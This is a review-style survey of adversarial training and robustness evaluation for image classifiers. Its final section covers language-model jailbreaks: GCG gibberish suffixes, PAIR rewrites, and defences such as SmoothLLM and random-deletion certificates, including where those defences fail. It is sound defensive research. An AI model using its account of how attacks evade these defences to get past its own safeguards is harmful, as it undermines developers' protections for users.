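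The penalty measures the difference in logits only at the image the inner attack finds. Training can reduce it by making the network barely react to any permitted change, as intended. Training can also produce a bumpy loss surface where the attack gets stuck at a harmless image, leaving the penalty small even though adversarial examples exist nearby. Engstrom and colleagues examined the loss surface and the paths attacks took across it to explain the failure. *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks* (2018) also identified gradient masking.

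*Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), a review, describes a variant of logit pairing that uses no attack and pairs clean images with each other, often from different classes. This variant also appeared to improve robustness, as did a direct penalty on the size of the logits. These results had given reason for suspicion, because training a network to give a cat and a truck similar scores should not help it resist an attacker. The apparent gain probably had more to do with how smaller scores affected the attacks.

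### When TRADES masks its gradients

TRADES also compares the outputs for x and x′. Zhang and colleagues stress its differences from logit pairing. One is that the TRADES attack maximises the same divergence that training then minimises, while the attack in logit pairing raises the loss on the label. But like logit pairing, TRADES measures the difference between outputs only at the x′ its attack finds.

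Li, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES*, trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-100 with β = 3. The two runs in the table differ only in their random seed.

| Run | Clean | PGD, 10 steps | Square Attack | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular | 53.6% | 24.4% | 24.3% | 20.3% |
| Unstable | 55.9% | 28.7% | 12.2% | 10.4% |

The second network is about half as robust as the first, yet a designer who looked only at clean accuracy and accuracy under PGD would choose it. Square Attack, which uses no gradients, reduces the second network's accuracy by over 16 points more than PGD does, which is a clear sign of gradient masking.

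Li and colleagues counted a run as unstable if accuracy under PGD was at least 8 points higher than under Square Attack. On CIFAR-100, with batches of 256 images, all ten runs were unstable at β = 1, seven of ten at β = 3, and none at β = 6. Smaller batches and higher learning rates made instability more common. On CIFAR-10, one of six runs was unstable at β = 1 and none at 3 or 6. The evidence therefore gives little reason to doubt published CIFAR-10 results with β = 6, the value Zhang and colleagues used for their main result.

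Most of these runs kept the learning rate constant, whereas designers usually lower it during training. When Li and colleagues lowered it, none of the three runs at β = 3 was unstable, but all three at β = 1 still were, with 28.8% accuracy under PGD and 4.8% under AutoAttack.

In an unstable run they examined closely, the network sometimes classified attacked training images more accurately than clean ones, so the inner attack was helping it. To detect this during training, they measured how much further the loss could rise, judging by the slope g at the attack's final image x′:

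$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} (x + \delta - x')\cdot g \;=\; \varepsilon\|g\|_1 - (x'-x)\cdot g .$$

For a single pixel value with a slope of 1 and a budget of 8 levels, the result is 8 − 8 = 0 if the attack has moved the value up by 8, and nothing more can be gained in that direction. If the attack has moved it down by 8, the result is 8 − (−8) = 16, and the attack has finished at the wrong end of the range.

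When this measure passes a threshold, the remedy adds Gaussian noise to the first ten batches of the next epoch (one pass through the training data), which moves the network out of the bumpy region. It also does not save a network whose value is too high. With the same seeds, average accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 12.9% to 20.0%, matching the regular runs. AWP did not solve the problem, although it favours a loss surface that is smoother with respect to the weights.

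### Robust overfitting

*Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training* (2022) describes adversarially trained networks that eventually reach nearly 100% robust accuracy on their training images but have much lower robust accuracy on test images. Past a certain point, further training lowers robust accuracy on test images, and classical regularisation does not prevent this.

Early stopping is the simplest remedy. The designer sets some images aside, attacks them after every epoch, and keeps the version of the network with the highest robust accuracy. Wang, Ye and colleagues did this for every method in their comparison, using ten steps of PGD. The attack has to be reliable, because selecting by a weak attack favours networks that mask their gradients, as happened with the unstable TRADES networks.

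Weight averaging keeps a second copy of the weights that training never updates directly. After each step, the system sets

$$\bar\theta \leftarrow 0.999\,\bar\theta + 0.001\,\theta ,$$

and it uses the averaged weights for prediction. The last thousand steps make up about 63% of the average, so the noise of individual updates largely cancels. Wang, Ye and colleagues list 49.9% accuracy under AutoAttack for adversarial training with weight averaging on CIFAR-10, and 83.5% clean accuracy. This is about as robust as AWP with two points more clean accuracy, and it needs no second attack.

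Smoothed labels make the training target less strict. An ordinary label trains the network to give the right class a probability of 1 even under the worst permitted change to the image, which encourages it to memorise difficult images. A smoothed label might set the target at 0.9 and spread the other 0.1 over the remaining classes. In distillation, another trained network supplies the probabilities, so the label for a cat that looks like a dog gives a higher probability to "dog".

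It is unclear how much smoothing contributes by itself. A method that combines distillation with weight averaging reached 49.8% accuracy under AutoAttack and 84.1% on clean inputs, nearly the same as weight averaging alone. Models trained with smoothed labels also need careful testing, since Lee and colleagues linked label smoothing to gradient masking in 2021.

### Catastrophic overfitting in one-step training

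Training with a single FGSM step needs two gradient computations per update, compared with eight for seven-step PGD. But with one-step training, accuracy under PGD can suddenly collapse within an epoch or so, while accuracy under the one-step attack stays high.

Suppose the loss on an image is 0.1, rises to 2.0 halfway to the edge of the perturbation budget in the attack's direction, and falls back to 0.1 at the edge. A one-step attack moves straight to the edge, where the loss is again 0.1, so training on the resulting image does not penalise the peak. PGD takes smaller steps and stops at the peak.

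Lin (2025), in *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks*, describes a feedback loop behind the failure. Some one-step adversarial examples do not mislead the network. Training on these abnormal examples distorts the decision boundary further, which produces more of them. At a perturbation budget of 16/255, the collapse occurred in the ninth epoch. Lin reports that suppressing the abnormal examples prevents the collapse.

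Lin's later work attributes the collapse to "pseudo-robust shortcuts" in the network, which let it withstand the one-step attack without becoming more robust. Changing the weights by amounts that adapt as training proceeds disrupts these shortcuts. This method resembles AWP but has a different purpose.

A gradient-alignment penalty, which Andriushchenko and Flammarion proposed in 2020, tries to keep a single step accurate:

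$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{\eta}\Big[1 - \cos\big(\nabla_x L(x),\, \nabla_x L(x+\eta)\big)\Big],$$

where η is a random change within the budget. If the loss is a straight slope, the two gradients point the same way, the cosine is 1 and the penalty is zero. On the far side of the hump, the gradient points back towards the image, so the cosine along that line is −1 and the penalty is at its maximum of 2λ.

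CURE and local linearity regularisation also make the loss more linear, but the cosine penalty depends only on the gradients' directions, so a network cannot reduce it just by making its gradients smaller. Training has to differentiate through a gradient, as in double backpropagation, which uses up part of the time that the one-step attack saves.

### How much of the progress comes from regularisers

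In CIFAR-10 tests by Wang, Ye and colleagues, network size made far more difference to robustness than the choice of regulariser. Replacing plain adversarial training with TRADES raised accuracy under AutoAttack by 0.9 points. Replacing the ResNet-18 with the WideResNet raised it by 4.2 or 4.3 points, depending on the training method, and raised clean accuracy by about five points.

Results from RobustBench, the public leaderboard, give a rough idea of how much factors other than the regulariser matter. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 adversarially trained models from the leaderboard with ordinary models in July 2026. The table shows the most robust model in each category. Its last column is an average over all the listed models that Bunzel could match with an ordinary network of the same or a similar design.

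| Test | Top model, clean | Top model, AutoAttack | Best ordinary model | Average clean accuracy lost, similar design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 93.6% | 75.3% | 99.5% | 7.6 points |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 95.5% | 87.3% | 99.5% | 3.5 points |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 75.1% | 44.8% | 96.1% | 17.5 points |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 78.8% | 62.1% | 91.0% | 8.5 points |

All four top entries use MeanSparse, a 2024 method from Amini and colleagues. Applied after adversarial training, it removes small deviations of a network's features from their average. This can also remove the gradient of those deviations, so these models should be tested with adaptive attacks as well as AutoAttack.

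The leading CIFAR-10 model is about 23 points more robust than the TRADES WideResNet that Wang, Ye and colleagues trained. It has 94 layers instead of 28, and its layers are 1.6 times as wide, so it has roughly ten times as many weights. About a quarter of the CIFAR-10 models in this category also use extra training data, and the largest models take a huge amount of computation to train.

These comparisons show that the regulariser contributes little directly, but they don't separate the effects of model size, data and compute. That would require experiments that vary one of them at a time. A regulariser can also help indirectly. For example, the main regularising term in TRADES needs no labels, so it can be used to train on unlabelled images. Extra data seems less important on ImageNet, since Bunzel counts only one model in 30 as having used any, though such counts can miss earlier training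 on other images.

The difference in scale also explains why papers from 2026 give such different figures for the state of the art. Wang, Ye and colleagues claim the state of the art with 51.7% on CIFAR-10, because they compare small networks of one design and, by convention, use no extra data. Habibi and colleagues compare their oscillator network with an adversarially trained model at 75.3%, a figure that matches the leaderboard. Their own random network, at a claimed 76.6%, would not qualify for the leaderboard. The newest model Bunzel found there dates from 2024, so a better one may exist elsewhere.

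### The cost in clean accuracy

The top robust model on CIFAR-10 has 5.9 percentage points less clean accuracy than the best ordinary model, and on ImageNet the gap is 12.2 points. Bunzel argues that papers on robustness hide this loss by leaving out the ordinary model's accuracy, and that a buyer needs to know whether 84% clean accuracy is a loss of two points or ten.

The best ordinary models are a harsh standard, though. CoCa, a foundation model trained on images and text, achieved the 91.0% on ImageNet. The same figure appears as the best result without extra data, which suggests that Bunzel's filter for extra data is unreliable.

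Comparing networks of similar design gives a closer estimate of the accuracy lost to adversarial training itself. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the average loss is 7.6 points, or 7.9 counting only exact matches. On CIFAR-100, the loss falls from 17.5 to 14.0 points with exact matches. These figures could still understate the loss, because some robust models had extra data that their ordinary counterparts lacked, and the ImageNet comparison uses ordinary networks trained with older recipes. One robust ImageNet model beats its ordinary counterpart by 0.4 points.

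Some methods aim directly to reduce the loss of clean accuracy that adversarial training causes. MixedNUTS, from 2024, combines a robust classifier with an ordinary one and has the highest clean accuracy in its CIFAR-10 category, about 95.2%.

Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) studied training images whose classification an attacker can change with a tenth of the usual perturbation budget. Weakening the training attack on these images hardly changed the network's robustness but could raise its clean accuracy, while weakening it on the other images greatly reduced robustness. Their method, RAAT, therefore uses smaller perturbations for images near the decision boundary. It also adds a consistency term, which makes the network's output for a blend of two attacked versions of an image match the blend of its outputs for the unattacked versions.

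On the ResNet-18, RAAT raised clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 82.9% to 83.7% and accuracy under AutoAttack from 46.7% to 47.9%. Improving both is useful, but Bunzel gives 93.0% for an ordinary ResNet-18, so the loss in clean accuracy fell only from about 10.1 points to 9.3. RAAT's lead over the best rival method in the same tests was 0.2 points under AutoAttack, no larger than the variation between runs. A second version, RAAT++, had the highest accuracy under PGD, at 54.9%, but reached only 47.5% under AutoAttack and had lower clean accuracy than plain adversarial training.

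## Learning features that small changes cannot flip

Adversarial training usually lowers clean accuracy, possibly because it stops a network from using patterns that help it classify. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argued that ordinary photographs contain many patterns that predict the label well but that an attacker can reverse with a tiny change. Ordinary training rewards a network for using these patterns, which makes it vulnerable.

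### Useful and robustly useful features

Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number, such as a measure of how furry the picture looks. They take two classes, with labels y = +1 and y = −1, and scale each feature to have mean 0 and variance 1. A feature is useful if it correlates with the label, and robustly useful if it still does after the worst permitted change:

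$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[y f(x)\big] \ge \rho > 0, \qquad \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\min_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} y f(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma > 0 .$$

Suppose a feature is always +1 or −1 and matches the label on 90% of images. Its correlation with the label is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. If an attacker can flip it on a third of the images where it matches, it still matches on 60%, and the correlation falls to 0.2, so the feature is robustly useful. If the attacker can flip it on two-thirds of them, it matches on only 30%, and the correlation falls to −0.4. The feature is then useful but non-robust, because it helps on clean images but misleads the classifier under attack.

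Ordinary training does not distinguish between robust and non-robust features, because any feature that correlates with the label can lower the loss. Adversarial training computes the loss on inputs that have already been attacked, so relying on a non-robust feature can raise it.

### One strong feature and many weak ones

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) presents a simple model in which accuracy and robustness conflict. Each input has one strong feature, which is +1 or −1 and equals the label y with probability p. It also has d weak features, each drawn from a normal distribution with mean ηy and standard deviation 1.

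With d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, a single weak feature has the right sign only 51.2% of the time. But the average of the weak features has a standard deviation of 0.01, so its mean lies three standard deviations on the right side of zero, and its sign matches the label 99.9% of the time. If p = 0.95, a classifier designed for high accuracy should therefore rely on the weak features.

An ℓ∞ attacker with a budget of 0.06 can shift the mean of every weak feature from 0.03 to −0.03, which points to the wrong class. The average of the weak features then predicts the right class only 0.1% of the time. The same budget cannot change the sign of the strong feature, so a classifier that uses only this feature has 95% accuracy with or without the attack.

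Tsipras and colleagues prove that no classifier can avoid the conflict. If the attacker's budget is at least 2η, a classifier with a clean error rate of at most e has a robust accuracy of at most

$$\frac{p}{1-p}\, e .$$

For p = 0.95, robust accuracy is at most 19 times the clean error rate. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy can therefore have at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% clean accuracy can have at most 76%.

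The proof works because the attack makes two kinds of input look identical. An attacked "plus" input with a correct strong feature has a strong feature of +1 and weak features that point to "minus". A clean "minus" input with an incorrect strong feature looks the same, so the classifier has to give both the same answer. Answering "plus" is right for the attacked inputs, which make up 95% of their class, and wrong for the clean ones, which make up 5% of theirs. Giving up one point of clean accuracy can therefore gain as much as 19 points of robust accuracy. More training data would not help, because the conflict is in the distribution.

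The conflict disappears if p = 1, because the strong feature is then enough by itself. Nobody knows whether photographs contain a set of robust features that good. Ilyas and colleagues describe a similar setting where a perfectly accurate and robust classifier exists but ordinary training doesn't find it. The feature account could explain the loss of several points of clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, but so could networks that are too small or poorly trained.

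Tsipras and colleagues found some support in real data. On MNIST, an ordinary linear classifier gave weight even to pixels that correlated weakly with the label, while a robust one ignored pixels whose correlation fell below a threshold. Ordinary training on only the better-correlated pixels also produced a robust classifier, and adding more pixels raised clean accuracy but reduced robustness. When training images were scarce, adversarial training improved clean accuracy, especially on MNIST. It began to reduce clean accuracy only once there were enough images for ordinary training to make good use of the fragile patterns.

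Adversarial training doesn't have to drop a fragile feature completely. Ilyas and colleagues analysed two classes with normal distributions, whose means are μ and −μ and whose covariance matrix is Σ. The best ordinary classifier uses the weights Σ⁻¹μ, which gives a feature with little noise a large weight even if the class means are close together. They show that for small ℓ2 budgets, in a slightly relaxed version of the problem, adversarial training replaces Σ with

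$$\Sigma_r = \tfrac12\Sigma + \tfrac1\lambda I + \sqrt{\tfrac1\lambda\Sigma + \tfrac14\Sigma^2},$$

where 1/λ tends to grow with the budget. The classifier then treats every feature as noisier than it is, and this matters most for the features with the least noise.

Suppose one feature has class means of ±1 and a standard deviation of 1, and another has means of ±0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.05. The ordinary weights are 1 and 40, which give a clean accuracy of 98.7%, but an ℓ2 change of 0.2 cuts accuracy to 9%. With 1/λ = 0.05, the weights become 0.91 and 1.6, clean accuracy falls to 88%, and accuracy under the same attack rises to 78%.

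### Training on images rebuilt from a robust model

If fragile patterns in the data cause the vulnerability, removing them from the training images should make ordinary training produce a robust network. Ilyas and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10:

1. They adversarially trained a ResNet-50 with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5.
2. For each training image, they recorded the activations of the last layer before the class scores, which are the features the network uses.
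3. They picked another training image at random and changed its pixels by gradient descent until it produced nearly the same activations.
4. They gave the rebuilt image the label of the image whose activations it copied.

The random starting image matters because any pattern that the robust network ignores should stay as it was, with no relation to the new label. A new network was then trained on the rebuilt images in the ordinary way, without any attack, and tested on the normal test photographs. The control used images rebuilt from the features of an ordinary network.

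| Training | Clean | PGD, ℓ2 0.25 | PGD, ℓ2 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, original images | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, original images | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |
| Ordinary, images rebuilt from the robust network | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
| Ordinary, images rebuilt from the ordinary network | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0.0% |

Training on the images rebuilt from the robust network gave far more robustness than training on the control images, though far less than adversarial training. Ilyas and colleagues attacked the resulting network with up to 2,500 steps of PGD and tried a second loss function, and accuracy at the smaller perturbation budget levelled off at about 48%.

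### The rebuilt images under AutoAttack

These tests came before AutoAttack. In *Can we achieve robustness from data alone?*, Tsilivis, Su and Kempe (2022) made their own set of rebuilt images from a network with ℓ∞ adversarial training and trained four kinds of network on it. At 8/255, the networks kept between 7% and 53% accuracy under 20 steps of PGD, but at most 0.4% under AutoAttack. Networks trained on Ilyas and colleagues' published set kept only between 0.2% and 6.9% at an ℓ2 budget of 0.5.

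The failure resembles that of defensive distillation. The networks were extremely confident about almost every image, so the loss gradient nearly vanished on the images they classified correctly. On one small network, accuracy was 52.2% under the part of AutoAttack that uses cross-entropy and 0.0% under the part that is unaffected by rescaling the scores.

Tsilivis and colleagues found the same problem in their own method, adv-KIP, which optimises the training images. It uses kernel regression, which predicts an image's label from its similarity to each training image. The fitted model has an explicit formula, so they could compute how each training pixel affects the loss under PGD and adjust the pixels to reduce it. A small network trained on the resulting images had 67.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under PGD but 0.0% under AutoAttack. The same network with adversarial training had 31.5% and 26.2%.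 The training data alone had caused the obfuscated gradients in adv-KIP, whereas earlier cases came from the design of the model.

Some of the collapse may come from how they trained the networks. They chose each network's learning rate by its accuracy under PGD, which favours networks that mask their gradients. They also left out data augmentation, the usual random flips and crops of training images. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) found that flips and crops raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 8.2% to 19.5% on their version of the ℓ2 rebuilt set, at a budget of 0.5.

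The 19.5% is close to the 21.9% in the table, which suggests that the original result was roughly right for networks trained in the usual way. Li, Wang and colleagues still call the rebuilt features non-robust. That seems too strong, since ordinary training on normal images gives 0%. Removing fragile patterns from the data seems to help, but not nearly enough to replace adversarial training.

### Training on labels that look wrong

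In their other experiment, Ilyas and colleagues tested whether fragile patterns are enough to recognise real photographs. They chose a target class for each training image, used PGD to alter the image so that an ordinary network would predict that class, and relabelled it as that class. On CIFAR-10 they limited the change to an ℓ2 norm of 0.5, so a picture of a dog might still look like a dog but have the label "cat". They trained a new network on these images and tested it on normal photographs with their true labels.

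In one version they chose the target class at random. In the other they always chose the next class in the list, so the visible object still predicted the new label during training, but a model that relied on this pattern would misclassify every normal photograph. Restricted ImageNet, in the table, groups many ImageNet classes into nine broad ones, such as dogs and birds.

| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
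|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, random labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, next-class labels | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would give about 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10. The network trained with next-class labels did much better, although no label in its training set matched the object visible in the image. It must have learned the faint patterns that PGD added to get a dog classified as a cat, and these patterns must also occur in real photographs of cats.

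A control experiment supports this reading. When the altered images came from a robust network, a new network trained on them with next-class labels was only 5.8% accurate, and 65.5% of its answers were the class after the true one. With no useful faint patterns to learn, it had learned to recognise the visible objects and label them as the next class.

The result also suggests why adversarial examples transfer between models. Networks trained on similar photographs should learn many of the same fragile patterns, so a change that reverses a pattern for one network will often reverse it for another. Ilyas and colleagues trained five kinds of network on the next-class images. The kinds that learned most from these images were also fooled most often by transferred adversarial examples.

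### Replies and rival explanations

Several researchers replied to the paper in the same year, and Ilyas and colleagues summarise some of their objections. Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples that do not transfer to other networks. A network trained on them did not become a good classifier, so some adversarial examples do not rely on patterns that predict the label. Ilyas and colleagues accept this. They claim that useful but fragile patterns are enough to make networks vulnerable, and other causes may exist.

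Goh pointed out that the changes in the random-label experiment might also shift robust features slightly towards the target class, which could account for some of the 63.3% accuracy. He estimated that this leakage contributes a small amount. It can't easily explain the result with next-class labels, where robust features point to the wrong answer.

He also showed that the definition covers features it perhaps shouldn't. Let r be a feature that always equals the label and that no attacker can change, and let u be +1 or −1 at random, independent of the label and easy to flip. The combination (r + 2u)/√5 has a correlation of 0.45 with the label on clean images and −0.45 under attack. It counts as useful and non-robust, although the part the attacker changes carries no information about the label. But if networks were vulnerable only through such combinations, the new network would have learned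 from the altered images to rely on u, which is useless on normal photographs.

It is also unclear how blind people are to the patterns. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), a philosophical commentary, cites an experiment in which people picked the label they thought a computer would give to an adversarial image. For most of the images, they picked the computer's label at rates well above chance. This is weaker evidence than unprompted recognition would be, since a faint resemblance is enough to choose between given labels.

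Li, Wang and colleagues question whether the fragile patterns are real features at all, arguing that a real feature should be useful whatever the learning task. They compared ordinary training on labels with three methods that learn from unlabelled images. One matches different views of the same image, one fills in hidden patches, and one is a diffusion model. After training, they fitted a linear classifier to each network's internal representation and divided its accuracy by the accuracy the same method achieved on normal images.

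On CIFAR-10, the worst ratio across the four methods was 0.79 for images rebuilt from a robust network and 0.31 for images rebuilt from an ordinary one. Fragile patterns extracted from a network trained to match views gave 60% accuracy with the same method but only 19% with ordinary training on labels. Adversarial examples transferred well between different network designs trained on labels, but poorly between training methods, even when the design was the same.

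They conclude that fragile patterns are shortcuts specific to one way of learning, much like a backdoor, which is a meaningless mark that an attacker plants in the training images to trigger a chosen label. The comparison is imperfect because fragile patterns help on clean test photographs, which don't contain a planted mark. The test may also be more biased against fragile patterns than it appears. An image rebuilt from an ordinary network still mostly shows the random picture it started from, and a method that doesn't use labels is unlikely to preserve a faint pattern instead of the visible object. The experiment still gives good evidence that adversarial examples depend on the training task, which the original account did not predict.

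*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) proposes a different cause: superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions, so their directions overlap and interfere. In 100 dimensions, two random directions typically overlap by about 0.1. If 400 unrelated features each overlap this much with the direction for "dog", an attacker who shifts each feature by 0.05, whichever way helps the attack, changes the "dog" score by 400 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 2 without adding anything that looks like a dog. Small changes add up similarly in a linear classifier, but here the weakness comes from how the network stores features rather than from patterns in the photographs.

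The next-class experiment is a difficult test for any such explanation. If the overlaps were accidents of one network, altered images made with that network should not teach another to recognise normal photographs. Interference could still be the cause if networks trained on the same data arrange their features similarly, or it could explain the adversarial examples that do not transfer, such as Nakkiran's.

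### Defences that act inside the network

Some defences add modules that change a network's activations to suppress fragile features. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (Gonçalves, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes several of these modules, and nearly all the ones with measurable robustness are used in addition to adversarial training.

Xie and colleagues proposed denoising layers, which average each activation with similar activations elsewhere in the image. This removes disturbances that differ from place to place. But the average has an ordinary gradient, which an attacker can use to search for changes that match across those places and survive the averaging, as with the shifted copies of Lao and colleagues.

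Sparse activations discard small signals. K-winners-take-all does not require adversarial training, but even with it, kept almost no accuracy under the attack by Tramèr and colleagues. MeanSparse, which the top leaderboard models use, needs a network that has already had adversarial training. An attack designed for MeanSparse could use BPDA, treating the step that removes small deviations as the identity when computing gradients.

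Other modules work on whole channels. CAS and CIFS, both from 2021, suppress the channels that seem to carry fragile features in each image. FSR (2023) separates robust from fragile features and tries to recover useful information from the fragile ones, and FTA2C (2026) refines this. The table shows what each module added to an adversarially trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, as Gonçalves and colleagues report. A3 is their own module.

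| Module | Clean | PGD, 20 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.0% | 49.1% | 44.3% |
| CAS | 82.5% | 50.0% | 43.4% |
| CIFS | 80.6% | 51.3% | 43.7% |
| FSR | 82.8% | 51.5% | 45.9% |
| FTA2C | 82.4% | 52.0% | 45.4% |
| A3 | 84.4% | 58.7% | 47.3% |

CAS and CIFS improved accuracy under PGD but slightly reduced it under AutoAttack. The gains from FSR and FTA2C shrank to between one and two points.

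A3, short for activation amplification and attenuation, gives each channel a mask value m close to 0 or 1. It then compares the total size of the masked activations, s₂, with the total size of all the activations, s₁:

$$r = \frac{\ln(1+s_2)}{\ln(1+s_1)} .$$

The module multiplies masked channels by 1 − r and the others by r. If the masked channels account for 500 of a total of 1,000, r is 0.90, so the masked channels shrink to a tenth of their size and the rest hardly change. During training, the module also makes an amplified copy, multiplying the masked channels by 1 + r and the others by 2 − r. One term in the loss penalises the network when the attenuated version of an attacked image does worse than the amplified copy. Another pulls the attenuated outputs for clean and attacked images together and pushes them away from the amplified ones. The network uses only the attenuated version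 to make predictions.

A3 has the highest accuracy in the table under both attacks and lowers clean accuracy by less than a point. But it improves accuracy by 9.5 points under PGD and only 3.0 under AutoAttack. Accuracy is 11.4 points lower under AutoAttack than under PGD with A3, compared with 4.8 points lower without it, so PGD misses many more adversarial examples when the module is present.

Gonçalves and colleagues chose a differentiable mask to avoid the obfuscated gradients of k-winners-take-all, but a differentiable function can still be almost flat. Their mask adds random noise to a learned score, divides the sum by a temperature of 0.1, and applies a logistic function. When the sum is 1, the mask is 0.99995 and its slope is about 0.0005, so the gradient gives an attacker almost no information about how to switch the channel off. An attacker could use a higher temperature to compute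 gradients and the real temperature for predictions, and average over the noise if the system still draws it at prediction time. Until someone tries this, the three-point gain under AutoAttack is best read as an upper limit on what the module adds.

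## The same defences in language models

Nearly all the evidence so far comes from image classifiers. Language models face a related attack called a jailbreak, in which someone writes a prompt that gets a model to answer a request its developers trained it to refuse. The defences have counterparts for language models, but text has no natural equivalent of the perturbation budget.

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list. An attacker can swap one token for another but can't change it by a small amount such as 8/255, as they could a pixel value. Huang, Marchant and colleagues (2023), in *RS-Del*, point out that an ℓp norm also compares only sequences of equal length and treats two sequences as very different if they are slightly misaligned. They instead use edit distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that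 turns one sequence into the other.

Edit distance is a poor guide to meaning, though. One edit, such as adding "not", can reverse a request, while a paraphrase can replace every word without changing the request. Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2025), in *AdaptDel*, concede that edit distance is only a "syntactic surrogate" for attacks that preserve meaning.

The attacker also has little reason to keep the change small. Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023) note in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* that someone trying to get past a model's safeguards doesn't need to hide the attack from people, and that the added text can be longer than the request itself.

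### Altering copies of a prompt and voting

Some automated attacks, of which GCG is the best known, add a string of gibberish to a request. Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023), in *SmoothLLM*, found that these strings are fragile, and that changing a tenth of their characters usually disables them. Their defence works as follows:

1. Make N copies of the prompt and change q% of the characters in each copy at random.
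2. Run the language model on every copy.
3. Use a separate judge to label each response as a jailbreak or not.
4. Take a majority vote, and return a randomly chosen response that agrees with it.

The guarantee assumes that an attack always fails once k or more of its characters change. If a single altered copy disables the attack with probability α, the whole system does so with probability

$$\sum_{t=\lceil N/2\rceil}^{N}\binom{N}{t}\alpha^t(1-\alpha)^{N-t}.$$

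The attacked prompts for Llama 2 averaged 168 characters, 95 of them in the added string. Changing 10% of such a prompt alters 16 characters. For k = 8, one copy disables the attack nearly 80% of the time, and a vote over ten copies does so about 99% of the time. But voting makes the likelier outcome even more likely, so if one copy's chance of disabling the attack, α, were 40%, ten copies would stop it only 37% of the time.

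SmoothLLM's guarantee is much weaker than the Gaussian certificate for images, which holds for any network and any change within the radius. SmoothLLM's guarantee depends on the attack being fragile, and an attacker can try to find one that isn't.

Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, tested the assumption on Llama 2 and Vicuna, two models with 7 billion weights each. As they changed more characters, attack success fell roughly exponentially instead of dropping to zero. They propose a weaker assumption, that an attack still works with probability at most ε after k changes. In their worked example, k = 6 and ε = 0.05, and they suggest that ten copies are typically enough to stop 95% of attacks.

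However, their ε is an average over many attacks, while the formula is valid only if it holds for each one. Suppose one attack in twenty always survives the changes and the others never do. The average is then 5%, but extra copies will never stop that one attack. Kumarappan and Mehrotra also assume the attacker does not adapt to the defence, so their certificate is closer to a forecast for familiar attacks than to a guarantee.

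In the first tests, SmoothLLM with more than six copies cut GCG's success rate from 98% to below 1% on Vicuna, and from 51% to below 1% on Llama 2. It did less well against PAIR, which rewrites requests in ordinary language. PAIR's success rate fell by half on Vicuna and GPT-4, but by a factor of 29 on GPT-3.5.

Ten copies take ten times as many model runs, but two copies cut GCG's success to 13.9% on Vicuna and 3.1% on Llama 2. The altered prompts also lead to worse answers. With 5% of characters changed and 20 copies, Llama 2's score on a test of everyday physical reasoning fell from 76.7% to 70.3%.

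Robey and colleagues report that a variant avoids this loss on an instruction-following test by answering the original prompt when the vote finds no jailbreak. As they describe it, the variant seems to let through the attacks that the defence is meant to stop. If changing the characters disables an attack, the vote finds no jailbreak, and the model then receives the original prompt with the attack intact.

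### Certificates from deleted tokens

Random deletion gives a guarantee closer to the one for images. The system deletes each token with probability p, classifies what is left, and repeats this many times to take a vote. If an attacker changes r tokens, all r of them disappear from a copy with probability pʳ, and that copy looks as if the attack had never happened. The winning class's share of the vote, μ, can therefore fall by at most 1 − pʳ. With two classes and an ordinary majority vote, the label is safe up to

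$$r = \left\lfloor \frac{\log\left(\tfrac32-\mu\right)}{\log p} \right\rfloor$$

edits. Deleting 90% of the tokens with a unanimous vote certifies six edits. The proof covers insertions and deletions as well as substitutions, and it holds for any classifier.

Huang, Marchant and colleagues applied this to MalConv, a malware detector that reads a program's bytes. The defended detector had a certified accuracy of 91% at 128 edits, using about a thousand queries per file. Under the formula, an ordinary majority vote can certify 128 edits only if the system deletes more than 99.4% of the bytes. At that rate, a file of a million bytes would have about 5,000 left, but a twenty-word sentence would usually lose every word.

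*AdaptDel* therefore deletes a larger share of longer texts. On four text-classification tasks, this raised the average certified radius by more than 50% compared with earlier methods and lowered clean accuracy by at most two points. Each certificate used 4,000 altered copies. These certificates cover a label, such as "spam", but not the wording of a chatbot's reply.

Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*, apply a similar idea to a language model that labels prompts as safe or harmful. Their system hides a random share of the user's tokens but always keeps the application's own instructions. They fine-tune the model to handle the missing tokens, and report certified robustness to 14 or 15 changed tokens on average while keeping 70% of the tokens visible.

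Those radii do not follow from the proof, which derives a stricter condition than the one in the theorem. If 70% of the tokens stay visible, a single changed token appears in 70% of the copies and could in principle decide the vote. The system has to hide more than half of the tokens to certify even one change. On MMLU, a broad exam of academic knowledge, the model scored 67.9% with 70% of the tokens visible, 62.4% with 40% and 34.2% with 10%. Even with only 10% visible, the system could certify only about six changes.

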